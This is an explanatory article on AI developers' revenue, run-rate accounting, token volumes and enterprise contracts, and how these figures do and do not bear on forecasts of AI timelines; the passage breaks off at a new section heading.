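# AI Developer Revenue and Usage Growth as Evidence about AI Timelines

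## Revenue, usage and AI timelines: the terms and the basic question

AI developers are companies that train leading general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their sales have grown at a pace with few precedents. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of about $100 billion a year in August 2026, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year. Forecasters increasingly treat such figures as evidence about when far more powerful AI will arrive.

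Beliefs about that arrival date are called AI timelines. People usually state them as probabilities, such as a 25% chance by 2032, and call them short or long depending on how soon the date is.

AI timelines may forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or of transformative AI. AGI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as people, though definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because AGI is defined by ability rather than effect, a developer could build it and keep it in-house, or a government could restrict it, and little outside would change for a while. Many narrower systems, each poor at things people find easy, could also together reorganise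 the economy. Revenue is an economic effect, so it bears more directly on transformative AI than on AGI.

AI developers sell monthly subscriptions for chat assistants and coding tools to individuals and firms. Companies that build a model into their own software pay to use its API, the interface through which programs call the model. Developers usually bill API use by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. Large organisations sign enterprise contracts, which can combine a fee per employee with charges for use. OpenAI also sells advertising, a business still at an early stage in August 2026 according to *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

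The revenue mix affects how steady the income is. Patience (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that enterprises supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. A commentator in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called that revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". A customer who pays by the token can cut back at short notice. Usage is the number of people, requests or tokens a model serves, and it differs from revenue because much of it brings in no money.

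### Run rate and recognised revenue

The figure that most often reaches the headlines is run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue: recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The software developer Willison (2026) remarked in May that Anthropic had made a habit of quoting it when announcing new funding, and supposed that the company took its latest month and multiplied by 12. The actual method is slightly different. Willison (2026) passed it on two days later from a Reuters column with an unnamed source, and Anthropic has since set it out in its S-1, the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public:

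run-rate revenue = 13 × (consumption fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

The first term multiplies four weeks of metered use by 13 to estimate a full year, since 13 periods of 28 days make 364 days. The subscription term uses 12 because subscribers pay monthly.

Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules (GAAP in the United States). It can differ a good deal from the run rate without anyone doing anything wrong. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic put its run rate at about $81 billion on 31 October 2026. Its recognised revenue for the third quarter was $16.956 billion, or about $67.8 billion annualised, so the run rate was almost a fifth higher. But the quarter ran from July to September, while the run rate was based on 28 days in October, so the two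 periods do not overlap. Ehsan calculated that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, much nearer to the annualised quarterly figure, and then rose 14% in a month.

Growth alone is enough to create this gap, and faster growth widens it. If a company's sales rise 2% every month, its run rate at the end of the year is about 11% above the revenue it booked over those twelve months. If sales rise 10% every month, the run rate is 60% above. A run rate will therefore always exceed the past year's revenue while sales are growing quickly, and if growth stops, annual revenue catches up within a year.

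Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its run rate is neither a substitute for GAAP revenue nor a forecast, that no independent party has verified it, that it can fluctuate because of holidays, and that it may include money from customers the company later finds in breach of its usage policies. Anthropic also expects run-rate growth to slow, perhaps sharply.

Figures from unnamed sources deserve even more caution. In October 2026 OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to a Reuters source in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. That was about $20 billion below earlier reports (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). An error of that size would obscure most of the trends a forecaster might hope to find in the series.

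### Gross and net revenue

AI developers sell part of their output through cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which keep a share of the price. Gross revenue counts the full price of these sales, while net revenue excludes the provider's share. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), if a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic books $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI books only the part it keeps, which Semafor put at 20 cents on the dollar.

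Accounting rules allow both treatments, depending on which company is the principal in the transaction, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the cloud provider as a distribution channel. OpenAI regards Microsoft as the principal for sales through Azure. However, OpenAI does not report everything on a net basis. The Decoder noted that it also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reports its total before that deduction.

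The difference between gross and net reporting explains some of the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures, but nowhere near all of it. In September 2026 Anthropic's annualised figure was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was about $40 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net reporting would cut its figure by 6–10%, which would leave it $19–21 billion ahead. Earlier in the year, a person familiar with the numbers told Semafor that OpenAI would add up to $8 billion if it counted gross. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, argued in an internal memo that Anthropic's method inflates its headline number. Dresser had an obvious interest in saying so, and Morningstar, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, was unconvinced that OpenAI's own metric met the standard for a public company.

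For questions about timelines, the growth rate usually matters more than the level, and the choice between gross and net reporting affects growth rates less than levels. If a company keeps the same method and sells a steady share of its output through cloud partners, the method doesn't change its growth rate. If that share rises, a company that reports gross revenue will show faster growth than one with identical sales that reports net. Industry totals can also count the same revenue twice, because the developer and the cloud provider may both record a customer's payment. You and Bye therefore cite an estimate that removes the duplicates, about $175 billion a year as of June 2026.

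### From capability to revenue

Using revenue to judge how capable AI has become assumes several steps. A model gains a capability, a person or firm finds it useful and buys access, and the purchase appears in the developer's reported revenue.

A model may gain a capability that no one would pay for, as when it gets better at contest puzzles but not at anything an office needs. Useful capabilities may not lead to purchases, because people use free versions, run open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download and run without paying the developer), or have not yet adopted the technology. Firms also buy AI because it is fashionable, as an experiment, or by mistake, so a purchase may not mean the product is useful. Finally, the reported figure may misstate purchases for the timing and accounting reasons given above.

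Willison relayed an anonymous account from Axios of a company that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month after it failed to set usage limits for its employees. If the account is true, multiplying that month by 12 would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate, about an eighth of the total at the time, while recognised revenue would rise by only the half billion.

Revenue can also change while capability stays the same, and can even move in the opposite direction. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026) reported that price reductions and contractual discounts cut Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of those reductions came with new model versions, so customers were paying less for newer models. Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology to more users and uses, can raise revenue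 without any gain in capability. You and Bye expect that if model progress stopped altogether, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for some time as more firms adopted existing models. They think how long the present growth can last depends partly on how much of it comes from diffusion rather than model progress, since diffusion slows markedly after a few years.

Revenue also contributes to AI progress, because developers spend it, and the investment it attracts, on computing power to train better models. You and Bye describe this as a feedback loop in which better AI brings more revenue, which buys more computing power, which leads to better AI. Someone could therefore doubt that revenue measures capability well and still think that it shortens timelines.

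### Two claims that look alike

People discussing AI revenue and timelines often confuse the claim that AGI would bring very large revenue with the claim that very large revenue would show that AGI is here or near.

AGI could be expected to generate large revenue because employers pay an enormous amount for cognitive work, and a system that could do nearly all of it would compete for much of that money. This might not happen if competition between developers pushed prices down until most of the gain went to customers, or if the first developer to succeed used the system itself and sold little. Still, if the argument is even roughly right, an AI industry with modest sales probably does not yet have AGI on general sale.

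Inferring AGI from high revenue requires a further premise, that hardly anything except AGI could produce that much revenue. The largest companies in the world already take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year without AGI, so AI developers could presumably reach that level with very good coding tools and office assistants. The premise becomes more plausible as revenue rises. You and Bye note that a new industry with more than $10 trillion a year in sales would have a dramatic effect on the world, and revenue at that level comes close to showing transformative AI by definition. Revenue of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world economy, does not. Some forecasters extrapolate from current revenue growth to reach the higher figures, and that step needs its own defence.

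How a revenue figure should change someone's timelines depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that figure is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the prior odds of the first hypothesis against the second by this ratio gives the new odds.

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) and long timelines 75%. Before next year's figures come out, the forecaster writes down how likely each outcome would be under short timelines and under long ones.

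| Growth in developers' revenue over the year | Probability if timelines are short | Probability if timelines are long | Likelihood ratio | Belief in short timelines afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 10% |
| Grows two- to fivefold | 75% | 65% | 1.15 | 28% |
| Grows more than fivefold | 15% | 5% | 3 | 50% |

If revenue triples, the forecaster's belief moves from 25% to 28%. Tripling is extraordinary for most businesses, but this forecaster expected something like it under both hypotheses, so it does little to distinguish them. Even a very surprising outcome would leave the odds unchanged if it had the same probability, say 5%, under both hypotheses.

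You and Bye found the growth of 2025 surprising and the acceleration of 2026 "simply astonishing". They offer two explanations. Coding agents may have become useful enough late in 2025 to set off a burst of growth that will fade, much as the one after ChatGPT's launch did. Or AI may be on its way to automating the whole economy. The acceleration supports the second explanation only to the extent that such a large burst was unlikely under the first, and people with long timelines can reasonably disagree about how unlikely it was.

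The same arithmetic applies when growth slows. In the table, the possible final probabilities of 10%, 28% and 50%, weighted by how likely each one is, average to the original 25%, as they must for any inputs. Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47% in the third. Anyone who would have counted another quarter at 144% as evidence for short timelines must count the quarter at 47% as at least some evidence against them.

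## Reported revenue of the leading AI developers up to December 2026

The figures for Anthropic's quarterly growth come from the prospectus in its *Form S-1* (2026), the most reliable source on any AI developer's revenue. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026, added its third-quarter results on 2 November and its run rate on 10 November, and listed its shares later that month. US law lets investors sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, so the company has good reason to get the numbers right, although the cover carries the standard notice that the regulator has not ruled on their accuracy. As a listed company, Anthropic must now report its results every quarter.

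OpenAI is still private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders learn about its revenue from investor briefings, leaks, and occasional on-the-record statements by executives. The same was true of Anthropic until October.

Two leaked figures for Anthropic's quarterly revenue were within 1% of the figures reported later. In August, Fortune (2026) reported from investor documents that Anthropic had taken in $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second. The filing gives $11.555 billion for the second. Bloomberg's early figure for the third quarter, cited by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was $16.8 billion, and the final figure was $16.956 billion. Press reports of run rates have been much less accurate, with OpenAI's September figure off by $20 billion. Two cases aren't many, but leaked quarterly revenue seems to deserve more trust than leaked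 run rates, probably because accounting rules define a quarter's revenue, while whoever quotes a run rate decides how to calculate it.

### Run rates since 2023

The table gives run rates in billions of dollars. Epoch AI compiled OpenAI's figures up to August 2025 from executives' statements, press releases and news reports, and rated each one for reliability. Most of Anthropic's early figures come from InterCapital, an investment firm, and the one for July 2025 comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The figure for May 2026 comes from Fortune, and the totals for the end of 2025 and for August 2026 come from You and Bye. OpenAI's autumn figures come from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Anthropic's come from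 its IPO filing, as reported by Ehsan. Entries marked "est." are calculated from the reported ones.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Growth of the combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.1 | – |
| End of 2024 | 6 (est.) | 1 | 7 (est.) | about 3× in a year |
| July–August 2025 | 13 | 4 | 17 | – |
| End of 2025 | about 20 | 9 | about 30 | over 4× in a year |
| April 2026 | – | 30 | – | – |
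| May 2026 | – | 47 | – | – |
| July–August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 105 | 3.5× in about eight months |
| End of September 2026 | almost 50 | 71 (est.) | 121 (est.) | – |
| End of October 2026 | 50 (est.) | 81 | 131 (est.) | 1.25× in under three months |
| End of November 2026 | about 50 | – | – | – |

Growth of 3.5× in eight months is equivalent to about 6.5× a year. From August to the end of October, the combined figure rose by about a quarter, equivalent to between 2.4× and 2.9× a year. That is less than half the pace of the first eight months of 2026 and a little slower than in 2024. The October total assumes that OpenAI's figure was $50 billion that month, as it reportedly was at the end of both September and November.

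Anthropic's run rate grew about elevenfold in 2024, ninefold in 2025, and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026. OpenAI's growth has been much steadier. Epoch AI tested whether one growth rate or two better fitted OpenAI's revenue, with a penalty for the added complexity of a second rate, and found an abrupt slowdown at the end of 2023. Revenue grew 13.8× a year before that point and 3.2× a year from then until August 2025 (90% interval 3.0 to 3.4). OpenAI's run rate rose about 2.5× between the end of 2025 and September 2026, which is close to the same annual pace. If it stays flat through December, 2026 will be OpenAI's slowest year since the launch of ChatGPT.

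InterCapital reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. He was almost certainly quoting an annualised rate. Anthropic's run rate roughly tripled that quarter, and tripling every quarter would produce 81-fold growth in a year. Actual 80-fold growth in the quarter would have put the run rate above $700 billion by April.

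### Revenue by quarter

Recognised revenue is less current than the run rate but easier to compare over time. The next table is also in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Anthropic | Change | OpenAI | Change | Combined | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Q4 2025 | 2.1 (est.) | +50% | – | – | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | +130% | 5.7 (est.) | – | 10.4 | – |
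| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | +144% | 6.7 | +18% | 18.3 | +75% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | +47% | 10.0 | almost +50% | 27.0 | +48% |

Anthropic's revenue for the nine months to September was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The estimate for the last quarter of 2025 is a full-year total of $4.6 billion minus the third quarter and the first half, which Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) puts at $1.16 billion. OpenAI's figures for the second and third quarters come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), and its first-quarter figure is calculated from the 18% growth in the second quarter.

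OpenAI's third-quarter revenue figure is unusually well supported. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the $10 billion total on the record, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. She said that businesses and consumers now each bring in half of revenue, and that since the second quarter business revenue had doubled and consumer revenue had grown 20%. These figures imply second-quarter revenue of $2.5 billion from businesses and about $4.2 billion from consumers. The total, $6.7 billion, matches the figure the Journal had reported months earlier. Business customers therefore accounted for about three quarters of the third quarter's growth.

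### Conflicting reports about September

The press reported three quite different figures for OpenAI's revenue run rate within two months. Bloomberg and The Information put it above $40 billion in mid-August, Axios put it near $70 billion on 29 September, and the Financial Times reported on 8 October that it was almost $50 billion at the end of September.

The August figure was too high, though perhaps not by much, because it included payments from Microsoft for sales of OpenAI's models to Azure cloud customers. OpenAI had stopped receiving those payments around April. Friar told investors that the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September. If it was $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $29 billion at the end of June, and steady growth would put it at about $38 billion in mid-August.

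The accounts of where the $70 billion figure came from don't fit together well. According to the Financial Times, it came from OpenAI's investors, who wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's. Mills heard from sources that it was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's sales to match Anthropic's method. The Information traced it to one unnamed investor, who estimated it after hearing Friar's remark about 70% growth. CNN's source denied that it came from OpenAI, while Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors at a separate event.

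Gross counting alone is unlikely to explain a $20 billion gap, since Semafor's source had earlier estimated its effect on OpenAI at no more than $8 billion. A simpler explanation, though only a guess, is that someone applied Friar's 70% to the August figure of $40 billion instead of the June figure. That would give $68 billion without any change of accounting method.

OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion is consistent with a run rate of $50 billion at the end of the quarter, but not with one of $70 billion. A run rate that climbed steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion over the quarter would bring in about $9.7 billion, while one that reached $70 billion after the same 70% growth would bring in more than $13 billion.

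Reports in late September also put Anthropic above $100 billion, but the filing implies about $71 billion. Grossing up partners' sales can't explain the difference, because Anthropic already counts those sales in full. The origin of the $100 billion figure remains unexplained.

### The slowdown in the second half of 2026

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell by about two thirds between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 47%. Growth also slowed in dollars, as Anthropic added $6.8 billion to its quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Still, 47% a quarter compounds to about 4.6× a year, and it is close to the roughly 50% growth in the last quarter of 2025, before the surge. The third quarter therefore looks more like a return to the earlier pace than a collapse.

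Judging by run rates, most of the slowing seems to have happened in late summer. Anthropic's run rate rose 38% from May to July but only about 9% over the next two months. It then rose 14% in October alone. Three months at October's pace would bring growth of about 48%, almost exactly the same as in the third quarter. Mowshowitz, writing before the October figure came out, had expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. One month is weak evidence of a pickup, especially in a run rate.

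The filing's warning that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, adds little information. Companies routinely put such warnings in prospectuses to protect themselves in court if things go badly, and no business can grow ninefold a year for long. It would have been more informative if Anthropic had said when it expected growth to slow, or by how much.

The evidence of a slowdown is newer and weaker for OpenAI. On 4 December, Forlini relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the company ended November with a run rate of roughly $50 billion. This was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. The sources partly blamed a poor reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports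 that they also told the Journal customers had not increased their spending. In October, OpenAI had told investors to expect at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which would require 40% growth in December.

OpenAI replied that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly" and that its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter. The second claim covers the months before the reported stall, so it doesn't bear on October and November. OpenAI would not tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate. Landymore says the company combines subscription income with a projection of recent use, which resembles Anthropic's formula. If that description is right, a flat run rate means that customers' current spending is flat, and isn't just the delayed effect of an earlier slow quarter.

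A flat run rate will take a while to show up in recognised revenue. If OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion through December, its fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. Headlines in early 2027 could then report 25% growth although the run rate had not grown since September.

### Why the combined series is the better signal

If a company cancels a $1 million contract with OpenAI and signs one for the same amount with Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue rises and OpenAI's falls, but total spending on AI stays the same. For a forecaster who wants to know how useful AI has become, that switch is mostly noise, and adding the two companies' revenues together removes it. You and Bye recommend doing this because Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and then overtook it, and some of its growth was bound to come at OpenAI's expense.

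Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue growth fell sharply while OpenAI's accelerated. Combined growth fell from 75% to 48%, a much milder slowdown than Anthropic's alone.

A company's momentum can also reverse within weeks. On 11 November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), published in The Straits Times, reported that OpenAI had regained momentum and showed signs of accelerating while Anthropic slowed. By early December, reports described the opposite.

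Only Anthropic counts cloud partners' sales in full. If a customer switches from an OpenAI model on Azure to Claude through a cloud provider, the combined revenue total can therefore rise by the whole price of the contract, even if the customer spends no more. This probably exaggerated the total's growth in the months when Anthropic was pulling ahead, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

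Customers can also leave both companies. Google's Gemini 4 Neon model is taking market share, according to data Forlini cites from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. Amazon released its own open model, Ergo, in early December. If some of OpenAI's missing growth went to Google, the two companies' combined revenue understates how fast demand for AI grew in the autumn.

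### Google, Microsoft and the rest of the market

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI inside much larger businesses, so their published accounts are only a rough guide to their AI revenue. Ehsan reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the third quarter of 2026, and that Amazon's cloud division grew 39% to $45.98 billion. These divisions also rent out ordinary computing and storage and resell other developers' models. Anthropic is a big customer of both, though Amazon doesn't disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic. Some of the money that Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet invest in Anthropic returns to them as payment for computing. Adding Google Cloud's growth to Anthropic's would therefore count some of the same money twice.

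Microsoft raises the opposite problem. If OpenAI no longer receives a share when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure, OpenAI's revenue no longer includes that part of the demand for its models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the large Chinese developers have no dated series comparable to the two above, so their sales can only be estimated by subtracting the other developers' revenue from an estimate of the whole market.

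Exponential View, a research newsletter about technology and the economy, estimates the generative AI market at close to $200 billion a year, as You and Bye report. The estimate of $175 billion for June 2026 is safer to use because it excludes double counting. OpenAI and Anthropic then had a combined run rate of roughly $85 billion, assuming about $29 billion for OpenAI and the midpoint of Anthropic's May and July figures. That leaves about $90 billion for other companies, which may include firms that build products on other companies' models as well as rival developers.

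By the end of October, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined revenue of about $131 billion a year. The whole market would have been about $220 billion a year if other companies' sales had stayed at their June level, and about $270 billion if those sales had grown at the same rate as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The two companies would then account for between about half and three fifths of the market.

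## Token volumes, paid subscriptions and enterprise contracts as measures of demand

A developer's revenue can double because customers use its models twice as much, because twice as many people sign up and use them lightly, or because a few large firms sign bigger contracts. Only some of these changes would suggest that AI is taking on more of the economy's work, and figures on tokens, subscribers and contracts help to distinguish them.

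### Token volumes

In late October 2026 Google's API was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than three months earlier (Rijo 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That comes to about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, or roughly 130,000 English words for every person alive, so people read very little of it. *The AI Revenue Rocket Ship*, by the investor Tunguz, put Google's monthly volume at 480 trillion tokens in May 2025. That figure covered Google's own products as well as its API. The API alone now handles about three times as much, so the total must have grown by more than that.

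Microsoft's and OpenAI's volumes are harder to follow through 2026. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers using metered features of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew more than 75% in the third quarter, and that agents on GitHub, its site for programmers, used more than twice as many billing credits as before. Microsoft gave these as growth rates without a starting level. The evidence for OpenAI is indirect. In OpenRouter's token rankings for one week in August, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna model came third and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came ninth, although Anthropic's run rate was well above OpenAI's at the time. OpenRouter cautions that token volume does not translate directly into requests, users or spending.

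Several things push token counts up faster than the work models do. Reasoning models, for example, write out long working before they answer, and developers usually bill it as output even though the user may never see it. A 200-word reply takes under 300 tokens, but the reasoning behind it can take thousands. Longer reasoning often improves the answer, but it adds tokens even when it doesn't.

Agents inflate the count much more. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor, and at every step it usually rereads the whole record of the task so far. If each step adds *k* tokens to the record, the total input over *n* steps is:

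k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1)/2

An agent that takes 50 steps, adding 2,000 tokens to its record at each one and rereading the whole record each time, reads 2.55 million tokens, although the final record is only 100,000 tokens long. At 100 steps it reads 10.1 million. A task twice as long therefore uses about four times as many tokens, unless the agent shortens the record as it goes. Part of the recent growth in token volume probably reflects agents taking on longer tasks, which is a real gain in ability, but the token count exaggerates it.

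Developers reduce the cost of rereading by caching, which means storing the processed form of text the model has already read and charging less to reuse it. Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced Claude model, costs $2 per million input tokens, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. At that price, the 2.55 million input tokens in the 50-step task would cost $5.10 without caching, or $0.69 with it if cached text cost a tenth as much. A token total that includes cached text would count all 2.55 million in both cases.

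Google also places AI-written answers above its ordinary search results, and each answer adds tokens even if the person wanted only a link, so the token total can overstate demand. The API figure mostly avoids this problem because outside developers pay for that traffic, though some add unrequested AI features to their products.

Token volume also does not measure what the output is worth. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens over 21 hours while helping to find a new enzyme system, whose function is still unknown. Google's API handles that many tokens in less than half a second.

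### Tokens times price

For metered sales, tokens and revenue are linked by definition:

revenue = tokens sold × average price per token

In this invented example, tokens grow tenfold while the price falls by three quarters:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 10× |
| Average price per million tokens | $2.00 | $0.50 | 0.25× |
| Revenue | $200 million | $500 million | 2.5× |

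Revenue is the measure most relevant to capability, because it reflects what customers were willing to pay for the output. Token growth may come largely from models rereading the same text. The average price per token falls when developers become more efficient, when competition increases, or when customers switch to smaller models. A fall in the price of a fixed level of ability would be evidence of technical progress, but the average price also reflects competition and customers' choice of model.

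Even the 2.5× revenue growth may not come from better models, because customers buy more when prices fall. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly they respond. With an elasticity of *e*, cutting the price to a quarter multiplies use by 4 to the power *e*. An elasticity of about 1.66 would therefore explain the whole tenfold rise in use without any improvement in the models. With an elasticity of 1, the price cut would raise use fourfold and leave revenue unchanged, so the 2.5× would have to come from better models or from diffusion. The right value for AI is uncertain, so revenue growth is easier to interpret when prices are steady.

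The same arithmetic applies to Google's 40% growth in tokens. If the average price of that traffic fell by 29% over the same three months, Google earned no more from it than before.

Price changes explain little of Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter. Adding back the roughly $600 million lost to lower prices raises that quarter's growth from 47% to only 52%, still far below the second quarter's pace.

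### Paying subscribers and everyone else

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users. Most of them pay nothing. OpenAI's consumer revenue was about $5 billion in the third quarter. If all of it came from people paying $20 a month, the price of Claude's basic plan, ChatGPT would have roughly 83 million subscribers, or 8% of its weekly users. The actual number could be higher because OpenAI also sells a cheaper plan, or lower because some of the revenue comes from more expensive plans and advertising.

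Employers buy many subscriptions as seats, one for each employee. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, had over 30 million paid seats by the end of June (Huamani, 2026, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*). The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Neither figure measures how many of these people use the software or what they use it for.

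Because the monthly fee is flat, subscription revenue doesn't show how much even active subscribers use the product. A subscriber who asks 100 short questions a month, with 500 tokens in each question and 500 in each answer, would use 60 cents' worth of tokens at Sonnet 5.5's API prices, which include $10 per million output tokens. Another who runs a coding agent that reads 20 million tokens and writes 2 million would use $60 worth. Both can be on the same $20 plan, if its usage limits allow. If the agent improves and the second subscriber uses it twice as much, the developer's subscription revenue stays the same until that subscriber hits the limit and moves up to a $100 or $200 plan.

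Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from usage fees and 21% from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026, while OpenAI gets about half of its revenue from consumers, mostly on flat plans. When existing customers use the models more heavily, Anthropic's revenue therefore rises much faster than OpenAI's. This difference in billing may explain some of the gap between their growth rates.

A change in billing method can also make revenue jump without any change in use, because customers start paying for use that a flat fee used to cover. Microsoft, for example, is about to turn on usage-based charges by default for eligible services under its Copilot Business licences.

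### Large customers

Anthropic's count of customers that each bring in at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, the count covers revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 and includes "prosumers", individuals who use the product professionally, as well as organisations. When Anthropic (2025) announced that its large accounts had grown nearly sevenfold in a year, it used a looser test based on run-rate revenue. One month at about $8,300 could be enough to qualify under that test, so the two growth figures don't belong in one series.

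The number of customers spending over $100,000 has risen about 12.5-fold, but much of that rise may come from existing customers spending more. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier, taken together, now spend roughly nine times as much. At that rate, a customer that paid $12,000 then would pay $108,000 now. Such growth is somewhat better evidence of usefulness than a rush of new sign-ups, since these customers had already tried the product.

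These roughly 11,900 accounts brought in $26.1 billion over twelve months, 74% of total revenue, or an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, roughly $230 each, which is close to the price of a basic plan for a year. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, counts 250 customers that pay $10 million or more.

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10%. They averaged about $1.7 billion each, so one firm's decision could visibly change Anthropic's growth rate. Revenue seems to be becoming less concentrated. Customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, which implies that the top five's share fell from nearly 30% in the first half of the year to 21%.

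Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue over the nine months came from customers who broke its rules. Fried notes that some outside experts suspect much of this came from distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to a very large number of queries. Such purchases suggest competitors think highly of Claude, but they aren't evidence that it is useful in ordinary work.

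### Commitments, revenue and use

The value of a signed contract, the revenue from it and the customer's use of the product can all differ. Suppose a firm commits to spend at least $12 million in a year and uses $4 million worth of tokens in the first six months. Revenue so far is $4 million, and $8 million of the commitment remains. If the firm uses only another $5 million worth by the end of the year, it still owes $12 million in total. A firm that pays as it goes may spend $50 million in the same year without signing a commitment.

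Companies report the unfulfilled portion of such contracts as remaining performance obligations. These combine payments received in advance with amounts due under non-cancelable deals, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Anthropic's obligations rose 28%, from $10.8 billion in June 2026 to $13.8 billion in September, while its quarterly revenue rose 47%. The September figure equals about eleven weeks of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

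*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the prospectus that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on customers who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has committed to buy computing power years ahead, and it has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with minimum spending. The falling ratio of customers' spending commitments to revenue suggests that those deals have not kept up with pay-as-you-go sales.

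Customers do switch providers. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower third quarter on users' dislike of several Claude releases and on a strong rival model from OpenAI.

Pay-as-you-go revenue has an advantage for forecasters because buyers can reconsider their spending every month, whereas revenue under a three-year contract reflects what the buyer believed when it signed. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and found that "the value didn't arrive". Many dissatisfied customers could have cut their spending at once, yet Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the following quarter. Either the disappointed firms were a minority of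 its customers by spending, or they expected the value to come later.

### If AI began to replace whole jobs

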